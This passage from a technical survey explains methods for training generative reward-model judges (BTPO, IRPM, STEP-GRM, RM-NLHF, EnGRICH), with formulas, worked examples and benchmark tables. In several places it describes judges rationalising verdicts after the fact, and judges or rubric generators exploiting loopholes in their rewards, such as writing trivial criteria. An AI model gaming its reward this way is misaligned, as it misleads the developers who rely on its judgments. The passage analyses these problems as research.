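- **Softening labels.** The loss treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right, which stops the classifier from widening the score gap without limit.
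- **Adding a margin.** The loss subtracts the estimated strength from the score difference, so a clear preference requires a larger gap. If the difference is 1 and the margin is also 1, the gradient weight is 0.50 instead of 0.27. (The printed formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, but this is presumably a slip.)

Other researchers have built on the idea. Huang and colleagues divide HH-RLHF into four quality groups by score gap, citing a follow-up paper, Wang, Zheng and colleagues' *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024). *DORM* (2025) first weights each pair by the model's uncertainty and the disagreement between predictions, then adjusts the weights to improve validation results. With 50,000 pairs, this produced a 12-billion-parameter reward model that scored 90.5 on RewardBench.

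Using the classifier's score gap to measure both preference strength and label quality can give pairs the wrong strength label. A gap near zero may mean that the two responses are equally good, that the classifier can't tell them apart, or that similar pairs have conflicting labels. "Slightly better" is a fair label only in the first case. The problem is worse with negative gaps, because a developer who ignores the gap's sign will mark a pair whose label the classifier strongly contradicts as "much better" in favour of what may be the worse response. Such pairs need checking before they get a strength label.

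The judge can also learn the classifier's biases this way. Averaging ten classifiers cancels the effects of training order, but not a preference for longer responses that all ten learned from the same data. In strength labels, this bias would teach the judge to exaggerate how much better a longer response is when it wins, although the human label would still determine which response should win.

Filtering by score gap could do more damage, because it would tend to remove pairs in which a short response rightly beat a long one. Length would then predict the verdict better in the remaining data than it did before. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes how edits that keep a text's meaning can reverse a reward model's preference, so a strength label may also partly reflect the wording.

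### Reasoning only when the quick verdict is uncertain

A classifier-like score can also determine when a judge writes a critique. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a pairwise judge whose first token is a quick verdict, A or B. The probabilities of these two tokens take the place of classifier scores. If they indicate enough uncertainty, the same model reasons before giving a final verdict.

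The team trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs from the RM-R1 training data. The offline stage applies a Bradley–Terry loss to the probabilities of the tokens A and B and penalizes any probability given to other tokens. In the online stage, adding the word "tie" to the prompt makes the model reason before giving its verdict. This stage uses GRPO, with a reward for each trace of 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for bad formatting.

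In use, the model computes two measures of confidence from the probabilities for its first token. One is the difference between the probabilities of A and B. The other is the average of −ln(probability) over the 20 likeliest tokens other than A and B, so a low value means the model is giving more probability to irrelevant tokens. The model reasons only if both measures fall below their thresholds. Each threshold is the measure's average over the training pairs that the quick verdict got right.

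Suppose that for the French Revolution pair, the model assigns a probability of 0.62 to A, 0.35 to B, and about 0.001 to each of the next 20 tokens. The two measures are then 0.27 and 6.9. With thresholds of 0.8 and 9, the model would go on to reason. If it instead assigned 0.97 to A and 0.02 to B, it would stop and answer A.

| 8-billion-parameter judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
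|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Always reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Reasoning when uncertain | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |

Reasoning only when uncertain was as accurate as always reasoning and used 22.5% fewer tokens. The saving was 39.1% on RewardBench but only 6.2% on JudgeBench, where most cases are hard. The average time per case fell by 27.1%, from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds, which is still far slower than the 0.12 seconds or so a quick verdict takes. A Skywork classifier built on the same Qwen3 model averaged 83.2 without writing anything, although it had trained on far more pairs.

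The judge was rarely wrong when it stopped early based on the confidence measures. It stopped early in 5,687 of 14,632 test cases and was wrong in 214 of those, and reasoning would have corrected only 64 of these errors. When Wu and colleagues ran both modes on every case, reasoning corrected 1,803 wrong quick verdicts but replaced 860 right ones with wrong ones.

They calculate that always choosing the better mode would give 90.3% on JudgeBench, and see this as room for better routing. The figure is too optimistic as a target because it can include answers that are right by chance. If two judges each guessed at random between two responses, at least one would be right 75% of the time, but a router couldn't tell from the guesses which one it was.

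In the same experiment, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored lower in reasoning mode when the team skipped offline classifier training before reinforcement learning. Its scores fell from 91.9 to 87.6 on RewardBench, from 88.2 to 83.4 on RM-Bench and from 72.4 to 70.7 on JudgeBench. The smaller judge's score fell from 69.4 to 55.1 on JudgeBench, where it often failed to give a verdict, but rose slightly on RM-Bench, from 84.5 to 85.0. Learning to give quick verdicts from fixed labels seems to have made the later reasoning more accurate and stable. However, the judges that skipped this stage also had less training overall, which may account for part of the difference.

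## Training the judge online on the Bradley–Terry likelihood

Online training with GRPO usually treats a preference label as the right answer, even when the decision was close. Feng, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling* that this discards the statistical model that makes classifiers reliable. They think this is why generative judges often do worse than a plain Bradley–Terry classifier unless they start from a very capable model.

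The paper's own method keeps the Bradley–Terry loss while letting the judge reason. It was renamed Bradley–Terry policy optimisation (BTPO) in the paper's March 2026 revision.

### Scoring a response by the probability of "Yes"

BTPO trains a pointwise judge, which writes an assessment of up to 1,000 tokens. The software then adds a question such as "Is this response good?" and uses the probability that the next token is "Yes" as the score. The judge doesn't have to write out a letter or number, so formatting errors can't invalidate the score.

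The score depends on the reasons that the judge happens to write. One assessment of response A in the French Revolution pair might praise its structure and lead to a "Yes" probability of 0.9. Another might complain that the causes are unranked and lead to 0.3. The preference label doesn't show which assessment is better, so Feng and colleagues average over everything the judge might write:

p(response) = average of P("Yes" given the reasons) over all possible reasons

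These averages replace the worths in Bradley and Terry's original formula:

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

The loss is again −ln of the probability of the labelled order. Since p can't exceed 1, the judge can be 90% confident in A only if p(B) is 0.11 or less. The judge therefore has to learn to answer "No" to the weaker response even when both are good. After training, "Yes" is closer in meaning to "people would prefer this" than to "this is good".

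### The gradient, step by step

The judge could write countless different assessments, so nobody can compute these averages exactly. For the logarithm of a single average, a standard result called Jensen's inequality gives a bound that is easier to optimise, but it doesn't work for a ratio of averages. Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient from samples instead. If p⁺ is the average for the preferred response and p⁻ the average for the rejected one, then:

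gradient of loss = −[p⁻ / (p⁺ + p⁻)] × (gradient of ln p⁺ − gradient of ln p⁻)

The factor in square brackets is the same misalignment weight as in an ordinary classifier, the probability given to the wrong order.

The gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p. Training can raise p by making "Yes" more likely after the same reasons, or by making the judge more likely to write reasons that lead to "Yes". In both cases, each sampled assessment counts in proportion to its share of the total:

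share = P("Yes" given these reasons) / sum of P("Yes") over all samples for that response

Suppose the judge writes four assessments of each response in the French Revolution pair:

| Response A: P("Yes") | Share | Response B: P("Yes") | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.7 | 0.438 |
| 0.7 | 0.292 | 0.5 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.3 | 0.188 |
| 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.063 |

The averages are 0.6 and 0.4. The probability of preferring A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6, and the weight is 0.4. If the label had favoured B, the weight would have been 0.6.

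To update the reasons, BTPO subtracts 1/4 from each share, because four equally favourable assessments would each have a share of 1/4. The most favourable assessment of A gets an advantage of +0.125, which the weight reduces to +0.05. The least favourable gets −0.05 after weighting. For B the signs are reversed, so the assessment that led to 0.7 gets −0.075 and the one that led to 0.1 gets +0.075.

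Unlike GRPO, BTPO doesn't divide these advantages by their standard deviation. If the weight were part of a GRPO reward, that division would cancel it, as it cancelled the consistency bonus in Raychev and colleagues' experiment.

The paper misprints the formula for estimating the weight. It puts the preferred response's total in the numerator, which would give 0.6 in this example and make the judge train hardest on the pairs it already ranks well. The gradient formula just before it has the correct numerator.

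Each update also changes the "Yes" probabilities that serve as the reward, so BTPO alternates between two updates. It first adjusts how the judge answers "Yes" or "No" given its reasons, then recomputes the weight and the shares and adjusts the reasons. The update to the reasons uses GRPO's clipping but no penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Feng and colleagues note that their estimates of the weight and the shares are consistent, so they approach the true values as samples are added. With few samples, the gradient estimate is biased because it divides by a sample average. Suppose half of the judge's possible assessments lead to 0.9 and the other half to 0.1. A single sample always has a share of 1, so the judge learns nothing about which reasons to write. With two samples, the average push towards the more favourable reasons is half its true size. With the four that Feng and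 colleagues used, it is 82%. In this example, the bias slows learning but doesn't change its direction.

### BTPO against GRPO and a plain classifier

Feng and colleagues trained judges from four chat models, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 3 billion and 8 billion. They used three sets of preference pairs:

- **Helpfulness and harmlessness:** 20,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs from HH-RLHF.
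- **Instruction following:** 14,407 training pairs and 784 test pairs. Llama 4 wrote the responses, and human experts judged how well they followed complicated instructions.
- **Maths:** 16,252 training pairs and 841 test pairs, with solutions by a 7-billion-parameter maths model.

Each model that Feng released is named after a single task, so they appear to be specialised judges rather than one general judge.

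With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the main text reports accuracies of 70.4%, 61.4% and 85.4% for BTPO. A pairwise judge trained with GRPO scored 64.7%, 52.2% and 53.7%. For the last two tasks, the appendix gives BTPO accuracies of 60.1% and 87.6%. The table uses the appendix's figures, which are probably correct because the main text's 61.4% and 85.4% also appear in the results for other starting models.

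| Qwen2.5-7B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise judge, GRPO | 59.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
| Pairwise judge, GRPO | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
| GRAM, a pairwise model that doesn't reason | 68.7 | 50.2 | 81.0 |
| Bradley–Terry classifier | 67.9 | 58.7 | 84.5 |
| BTPO | 70.4 | 60.1 | 87.6 |

The plain classifier came much closer to BTPO than either GRPO judge did. BTPO beat it by 2.5, 1.4 and 3.1 points with this model, and by between 1.3 and 9.1 points with the other three. Many of these gains are small for test sets of about a thousand pairs, but BTPO scored higher in all twelve comparisons, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

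The largest gain, 9.1 points, was in maths with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one test case, a response simplified the square root of 242 to 22. The judge worked it out itself, got 11√2 and marked the response incorrect. A small model may not manage the simplification in a single pass, so writing out the steps should help it most.

### Why the GRPO judges did so badly

In maths, six of the eight GRPO judges scored below 53%, little better than guessing. Some of this failure probably comes from formatting errors, which Feng and colleagues say are the typical cause of accuracies below 50%. They raised any such accuracy to exactly 50%, and eight of the 24 GRPO results are exactly 50.0%. The adjustment makes the GRPO judges look better than they were and hides how often they failed to give a readable verdict.

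None of the judges had an SFT stage. Feng and colleagues left it out because each method needs a different output format, and they couldn't have ensured equally good SFT data for all of them. Leaving it out puts GRPO at a disadvantage, since its judges, unlike BTPO's, have to learn a format. The comparison therefore changes both the training objective and the scoring method. A GRPO judge scored by its probability of "Yes" would have separated their effects, but the experiments don't include one.

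To test whether the GRPO judges failed because they lacked SFT, Feng and colleagues evaluated the released RM-R1 judge, which Chen and colleagues had trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT and reinforcement learning. It scored 62.7% on helpfulness and harmlessness, 52.2% on instruction following and 55.0% on maths. Further fine-tuning on each dataset left the first two scores unchanged and raised the maths score only to 55.9%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the GRPO judges failed because their training does not account for the structure of preferences, and that SFT would not have prevented the failure.

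The test weakens the formatting explanation, because RM-R1 had already learned its format. But training on more than 14,000 new pairs left a score unchanged to the first decimal place, which is odd and may mean the fine-tuning didn't work. J1 is also evidence against the broader conclusion, since its 8-billion-parameter Llama judge did well on RewardBench after GRPO without SFT. Verdict rewards can evidently work for a small model in some cases, so the near-random scores here may be partly due to the data or the training settings.

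### Which part of BTPO matters

Two further experiments, both with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, are more informative because they don't depend on the GRPO judges.

| Llama3.2-3B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Classifier reading the untrained model's reasons | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| BTPO without the misalignment weight | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
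| BTPO | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |

A classifier gained less than a point when given reasons that the untrained model had written in advance. BTPO gained more on all three tasks, so most of the benefit seems to come from training the reasons and the score together. Ready-made critiques also gave weak results in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

Removing the weight cut accuracy from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness and from 81.6% to 62.1% in maths. Without it, training pushes the two scores apart equally hard for every pair, including pairs the judge already ranks correctly. The loss becomes ln p⁻ − ln p⁺, which falls without limit as the rejected response's score approaches zero. The result shows that the push has to fade once a pair is in the right order. Feng and colleagues didn't test any other rule for fading it, so it may not have to follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

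### Comparing two groups of evaluations

BTPO uses one of the model's internal probabilities as its score. In *IRPM* ("intergroup relative preference modeling"), Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead train a pointwise judge to write a critique and then a score from 0.0 to 10.0. They first posted the paper in January 2026 as *IRPO* and presented it at ICML that year.

For each preference pair, the judge writes four evaluations of the preferred response and four of the rejected one. In the version that worked best, an evaluation of the preferred response gets a reward of +1 if its score is above the average score for the rejected response, and −1 otherwise. An evaluation of the rejected response gets +1 if its score is below the average score for the preferred response. GRPO then computes advantages separately for each group of four.

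Suppose response A in the French Revolution pair gets scores of 8, 7, 7 and 5, averaging 6.75, and B gets 7, 6, 5 and 4, averaging 5.5. A's first three scores are above B's average, so those evaluations earn +1, and the fourth is below it and earns −1. Their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. B's score of 7 is above A's average, so its advantage is also −1.73, and B's other three get +0.58. Comparing each score with a group average makes the reward less sensitive to one stray score than J1's pointwise reward, which compared single scores.

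Song and colleagues derived this rule as a rough approximation to the Bradley–Terry probability. They also tried a closer approximation, in which each evaluation's reward is its average Bradley–Terry probability against the four scores in the other group. Training with this reward collapsed as the judge's scores for the same response spread further apart.

The standard deviation in GRPO helps explain the collapse. Suppose A's scores are 9, 8, 8 and 8, and B's are all 2. The judge already ranks the two correctly, and A's Bradley–Terry rewards are all above 0.997 and within 0.002 of one another. Standardising turns this difference into an advantage of +1.73 for the 9 and −0.58 for each 8, so the judge keeps learning to give more extreme scores. Under the simpler rule, all four evaluations get a reward of +1, so their advantages are zero and the judge doesn't change. BTPO trains on a Bradley–Terry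 likelihood without collapsing, presumably because it doesn't standardise and its scores can't go above 1.

Song and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference after dropping very long inputs and pairs in which one response was only slightly better, which left about 21,000 pairs. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, excluding the weak preferences raised the average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 70.7 to 72.9. Requiring a lead of one extra point when annotators had marked a response as "much better" raised it to 74.0. Human strength labels were thus more useful as a margin here than as a separate term in Think-J's reward. Training the judge to give only a score, without a critique, lowered the average from 74.0 to 71.6.

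| 32-billion-parameter judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | PPE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training | 76.8 | 68.9 | 85.2 | 64.2 | 73.8 |
| IRPM, one evaluation per response | 79.6 | 74.6 | 87.3 | 67.2 | 77.2 |
| IRPM, average of eight evaluations | 84.8 | 77.7 | 91.2 | 71.7 | 81.4 |
| J1 | 90.3 | 71.4 | 93.6 | 71.8 | 81.8 |

IRPM's lead over J1 on JudgeBench, 74.6 to 71.4, may not be real. Song and colleagues took the results for competing judges from the original papers, and the figure they list for the smaller J1 judge is position-consistent accuracy, which is stricter than ordinary accuracy. If the larger J1 judge's 71.4 is also position-consistent accuracy, it isn't comparable with IRPM's score.

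Averaging eight evaluations helps partly because it breaks ties. A single evaluation gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of cases, which count as half right, and averaging eight reduced this to 0.47%. Song and colleagues measured a gain of 4.2 points, but breaking ties would account for less than 4 even if every broken tie had gone the right way, so averaging must also correct some wrong rankings.

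Song and colleagues also trained a classifier and a pairwise judge from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 21,000 pairs. Over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the classifier averaged 71.6, IRPM 77.1 and the pairwise judge 77.7. The classifier may be a weak baseline, since *Nemotron-Cascade* found that Qwen3 made worse classifiers than the older Qwen2.5. In a separate test with 8-billion-parameter judges and equal numbers of sampled traces, the pairwise judge scored 0.9 to 1.9 points higher than IRPM.

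*PaTaRM* (Jian et al., 2026), which appeared at about the same time as IRPM, also trains a pointwise judge from preference pairs, but has the judge generate criteria for each case. The two methods are about equally accurate. With 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, PaTaRM scored 78.7 on RM-Bench and 84.3 on RewardBench, while IRPM scored 77.9 and 85.7.

### What pointwise scoring saves

IRPM gives up a little accuracy to reduce the number of judgments needed for reinforcement learning. Comparing every pair among 100 candidates would take nearly 5,000 judgments, according to the conference summary of *IRPM*. Even a pairwise judge that skips most pairs needs more judgments than a pointwise one. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* compared each of eight responses with four others, making 32 comparisons per prompt, while IRPM needed eight evaluations.

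The time saving is smaller because IRPM takes longer to train. Song and colleagues timed three reward models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and then used each to train a policy model.

| Reward model | Training the reward model | Training the policy model | Scoring time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry classifier | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |
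| RM-R1, pairwise | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |

Training both models took 129 hours with IRPM and 168 with RM-R1. IRPM's advantage would grow if a developer used the same judge for several policy models. The classifier needed only 59 hours, so the reasons to prefer IRPM over it are accuracy and readable critiques.

IRPM's scores, which take less compute than pairwise judgments, were good enough to use as training rewards. With them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy model improved from 47.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. It scored lower when trained with the *Reward Reasoning Model* judge or an older Skywork classifier. Averaging four IRPM evaluations per response used about as much compute as the pairwise judges and raised the score to 56.6%, which was also higher than the score with RM-R1. A 14-billion-parameter policy model trained without reference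 answers reached 65.0%, compared with 66.6% for a model other researchers trained with them.

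## Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

BTPO and IRPM change how a judge is rewarded, but like plain verdict rewards, they don't check its reasons. A judge trained this way can get better at choosing responses while its explanations get worse. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both in a judge called STEP-GRM, which lists criteria for the case, marks which response is better on each one, and then gives a verdict. On HelpSteer3's validation pairs, its verdicts were right 72.75% of the time after SFT and 74.93% after GRPO with outcome rewards. Over the same GRPO training, the accuracy of its judgments on single criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%.

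The team attributes the fall to post-hoc rationalisation, in which the judge picks a winner from a superficial cue, such as length, and then marks the criteria to match. Outcome rewards encourage this because a trace that marks every criterion in favour of A receives the full reward whenever A is the labelled winner.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found a similar decline with a different measure. They split annotators' explanations into separate reasons and measured the share of these that a judge's critique contained. Outcome-only training lowered the share from 25.1% to 21.1%. On creative writing, which was not in the training data, it fell from 23.9% to 16.8%. After training, 62% of the judge's reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other, up from 18% before.

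A poor match with human reasons doesn't prove that the judge chose first and explained later. Testing for that requires changing a detail that shouldn't matter and checking whether the explanation changes with it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) altered the metadata labels shown to judges and found that their explanations often shifted to fit the new labels. The experiments cover only summarisation, and the paper reports no confidence intervals.

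Sun and colleagues' DeCert scores reasons once, before offline training. In reinforcement learning, the judge keeps writing new reasons, which need to be scored as they appear.

### A classifier that sees one criterion at a time

STEP-GRM is the clearest case of a classifier trained offline and then used online. The classifier, which Chen and colleagues call a probe, judges whether A is better, B is better, or they tie on a single criterion. It gives no scores, so it is not a Bradley–Terry classifier. It is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes a sentence or two of justification before its answer, which makes it a very narrow generative judge.

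The classifier's training data came from a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, which wrote criteria, a label for each criterion and a verdict for about 109,000 preference pairs. The team dropped evaluations whose verdict contradicted the dataset's label. They split some of the rest into single-criterion examples and fine-tuned the classifier on 10,000 of these. They used 20,000 full evaluations for the judge's SFT. For reinforcement learning, they chose 5,000 pairs that the fine-tuned judge got right in two to six of eight attempts, which keeps unanimous groups rare.

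During reinforcement learning, the classifier receives each of the judge's criteria separately, along with the prompt and the two responses. It does not receive the other criteria, the judge's labels or its verdict, so it can't copy the judge's conclusion. The team froze the classifier so that the two models could not adapt to each other.

The classifier may still have learned some rationalisation from its training labels. Qwen3.5 labelled all the criteria for a pair in the same text as its verdict, and may have biased those labels towards the winner.

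The judge's reward is:

reward = verdict reward + share of criteria on which judge and classifier agree + 0.2 × format reward

Suppose the judge writes four criteria for the French Revolution pair, marks all four in favour of A, and chooses A:

| The response should... | Judge | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| state the causes accurately | A | A |
| cover several kinds of cause | A | A |
| be easy to follow | A | tie |
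| make clear which cause mattered most | A | B |

The classifier contradicts two of the four labels, so the reward is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. A trace with the same verdict and all four labels in agreement would get 2.2. If a group of eight contained four traces of each kind, GRPO would give the better four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. With verdict rewards alone, all eight would get the same reward, so their advantages would be zero and the judge would learn nothing from the group.

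Full agreement with the classifier on the criteria earns as much reward as a correct verdict. A trace that wrongly chooses B but agrees with the classifier on every criterion earns 1.2, the same as one that correctly chooses A but agrees on none.

There is also a loophole, because the judge writes the criteria on which the classifier tests it. It could raise its agreement with trivial ones, such as "The response should be in English", which is a certain tie. STEP-GRM's other form of supervision works against this. For each pair the team has a reference rubric, a list of good criteria. The judge writes its trace without seeing the rubric. The same model then processes the trace again with the rubric in its prompt, and the software compares the two probabilities for each token:

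gap = ln P(token, with rubric) − ln P(token, without rubric)

weight = sigmoid(5 × gap)

A token gets a weight of 0.97 if the rubric raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.6, and 0.03 if the rubric lowers it from 0.3 to 0.15. An extra loss term, multiplied by 0.1, uses these weights to reinforce mainly the tokens that the rubric makes more likely. After training, the judge works without the rubric or the classifier.

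### What the classifier added

The table shows results on HelpSteer3's validation pairs. The middle column measures how closely the judge's criteria match those annotators used, and the last column measures the judge's accuracy on the matching criteria.

| Training | Verdict accuracy | Match with human criteria | Single-criterion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Outcome reward only | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
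| STEP-GRM without the classifier | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| STEP-GRM without reference rubrics | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| Full STEP-GRM | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

The full method scored 11.5 points higher on individual criteria and 1.75 points higher on verdicts than outcome rewards alone. The classifier accounts for most of the gain on individual criteria. Without the reference rubrics, the judge's criteria matched human criteria less closely than they did after SFT, which is consistent with the judge drifting towards criteria that are easy to label.

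The absolute accuracies may be too high. Hong and colleagues cleaned HelpSteer3-Preference by removing ties, multilingual pairs and duplicates, and found that about 918 of the remaining 1,553 validation pairs also appeared in the training set. STEP-GRM trained partly on HelpSteer3, and its paper describes no check for this overlap. The overlap matters less for comparing the rows, because all the judges drew on the same data.

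Chen and colleagues also varied the classifier while training a 4-billion-parameter judge. The scores are averages of RewardBench and RM-Bench.

| Classifier | Judge's score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.6 |
| 4B, untrained | 78.5 |
| 32B, untrained | 78.9 |
| 4B, fine-tuned | 79.7 |
| 4B, fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 79.5 |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 79.7 |

An untrained classifier of the same size worked no better than having no classifier, so offline training seems to be what made the trained one useful. The trained 4B classifier beat an untrained one eight times as large, and applying reinforcement learning to the classifier added nothing. Removing the tie option lowered the judge's score to 79.4. But all these scores are within 1.2 points of each other, and another set of training runs might rank them differently. The judge trained on outcome rewards alone scored 78.3, so process supervision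 improved the reasons far more than the benchmark scores.

### Matching human reasons

In STEP-GRM, a language model decides what counts as a good judgment on each criterion. Wang and colleagues instead compared the judge's reasons with those that people gave in HelpSteer3. GPT-5 first split each annotator's explanation into separate reasons that cite evidence. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. Another language model then matches the two lists one to one, so a single vague reason can't match several of the annotator's.

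One test case asks for adverts for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both chose response B, as the annotators had. But o3-mini praised B's emojis and its heading "Under 100 Characters", which matched none of the annotators' four reasons. o3 checked the length of the adverts, noted that response A never names the product, and matched three of the four reasons.

The reward is the verdict's score, 1 or 0, multiplied by the average precision of the judge's list of reasons. For each reason that matches a human one, the software calculates the share of matching reasons in the list up to that point. It then adds these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. Suppose the annotators gave two reasons and the judge lists three. If the judge's first and third reasons match, the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If its second and third match, it is (1/2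 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. The judge therefore gets a higher reward for putting the important reasons first.

Both factors matter. When the team rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted them.

| Judge and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
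| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The share of human reasons that the judge found rose to 37.2%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On creative writing, which was outside the training data, the share was 25.3%, only slightly above the untrained model's 23.9%. The new reward therefore mostly prevented the decline that outcome rewards cause there.

Under multiplication, a right verdict with no matching reasons scores zero, the same as a wrong verdict, even if the judge has a sound reason that the annotators didn't mention. Wang and colleagues are more lenient in RM-NLHF, the project that the French Revolution pair comes from. They give −1 for bad formatting, 0 for a wrong verdict, and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus of λ, at most 1, if the critique also resembles the human one. GPT-5-mini extracts the core arguments from both critiques and computes their F1 score, which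 is high only if the judge makes most of the human's arguments and adds few others. The bonus requires an F1 above 0.5.

The judge's original trace for the French Revolution pair would get a reward of 1 because it missed B's historical inaccuracies, while a trace that identified them would get 1 + λ.

The bonus improved a 7-billion-parameter judge on all seven of the team's benchmarks. The paper reports that the average rose from 61.6 to 64.8, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. Giving the bonus for wrong verdicts too lowered the average to 62.8. The critiques also became less formulaic. With the bonus, the judge used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs on HelpSteer3's validation pairs, compared with 1,633 for the judge trained on verdicts, and it wrote "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

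### Pairs that nobody has explained

In RM-NLHF, rewarding only the verdict on pairs without a human critique, while adding the bonus on pairs that have one, worked worse than ignoring the critiques altogether. The team attributes this to the inconsistency between the two rewards.

They therefore trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the pair and the judge's critique. They first trained it offline on critiques sampled from the untrained judge and scored against human ones. If left fixed after that, MetaRM became less accurate as the judge's writing changed, but updating it at every step on new critiques of the pairs that have human critiques kept it accurate. In their tests, using the updated version worked about as well as having human critiques for every pair. With the scoring run in parallel, the whole method made each training step 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter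 judge and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one.

This is weaker evidence against freezing STEP-GRM's classifier than it seems. MetaRM takes the judge's critiques as input, and these change throughout training. STEP-GRM's classifier takes one criterion and the responses, and the responses stay the same, so much less of its input can drift. Human critiques also correct MetaRM at each step, whereas STEP-GRM's classifier would have no new labels to learn from if it were updated.

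In EnGRICH, Li and colleagues grade the judge's critiques with MetaCritic, which has two parts. A rubric generator reads a pair and writes up to five points that a good critique should make, and a verifier marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. Both parts are first trained by SFT on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, using targets that Qwen3.7-Max derived from those critiques. During reinforcement learning, the generator continues to train while the verifier stays fixed.

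With m matched points, u missing and e incorrect, the critique's score is:

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If the judge makes two of four points, omits one and gets one wrong, q is 4/7, or 0.57. If it had omitted the other two, q would be 0.67. The reward is 1 + λq for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted trace.

The generator has to learn which points matter in the other 48,000 pairs, where it has only a label. For each pair it writes several rubrics, and each rubric scores the same set of critiques. A rubric's reward is the average, over pairs of critiques in which one should rank above the other, of:

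ln sigmoid(q(better critique) − q(worse critique))

This is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood again, applied to critiques instead of responses. A rubric that gives the better critique 0.8 and the worse one 0.3 receives −0.47, and one that reverses the scores receives −0.97. Critiques with correct verdicts should always rank above those with incorrect ones. Where a human critique exists, it also provides a way to rank critiques whose verdicts are equally right or wrong.

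Without human critiques, the generator can earn this reward by predicting the winner and listing points in its favour, whether or not they are the points that matter. Its prompt forbids it to name an overall winner, but listing A's strengths and B's faults conveys nearly the same information.

Li and colleagues also use the rubric when every trace in a group reaches the wrong verdict. They show the judge one of its failed critiques, with the rubric's points and the verifier's marks but not the right answer, and have it try again. If the new verdict is right, the new trace replaces the old one, and the judge trains on it as a response to the original prompt.

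The table shows averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| GRPO, verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Verdict × matching reasons | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

In these tests the two earlier methods did no better, or only marginally better, than plain GRPO. Researchers often tune competing methods poorly when they reimplement them, and the multiplied reward could use only the 12,000 pairs with critiques. Even so, the result suggests that the gains reported for those methods depend a good deal on the setup.

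Freezing the rubric generator after SFT lowered the Gemma judge's average to 66.7, below plain GRPO. Removing q from the reward lowered the average less, to 68.2, but harmed the critiques more. The share of correct verdicts with critiques that GPT-5.5 graded as unreliable rose from 17.1% to 25.8%.

### Learning from a written reason without scoring it

RM-NLHF and the multiplied reward reduce a human critique to one number for the whole trace. Hong and colleagues instead use the critique's text to correct individual tokens. They call the basic method self-distillation because the same model acts as student and teacher. The student writes a trace from the pair alone. The teacher also has the annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation in its prompt, and it computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in the student's trace. The loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence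 between the student's and teacher's probabilities. The method doesn't reward the verdict, although the annotator's explanation will often reveal it to the teacher.

Suppose the judge is about to name its first criterion for the French Revolution pair. As the student, it gives "structure" a probability of 0.8 and "accuracy" and "depth" 0.1 each. The teacher, whose input includes the fact that B contains historical inaccuracies, gives "accuracy" 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each. The divergence at this token is 0.54, and the update moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities.

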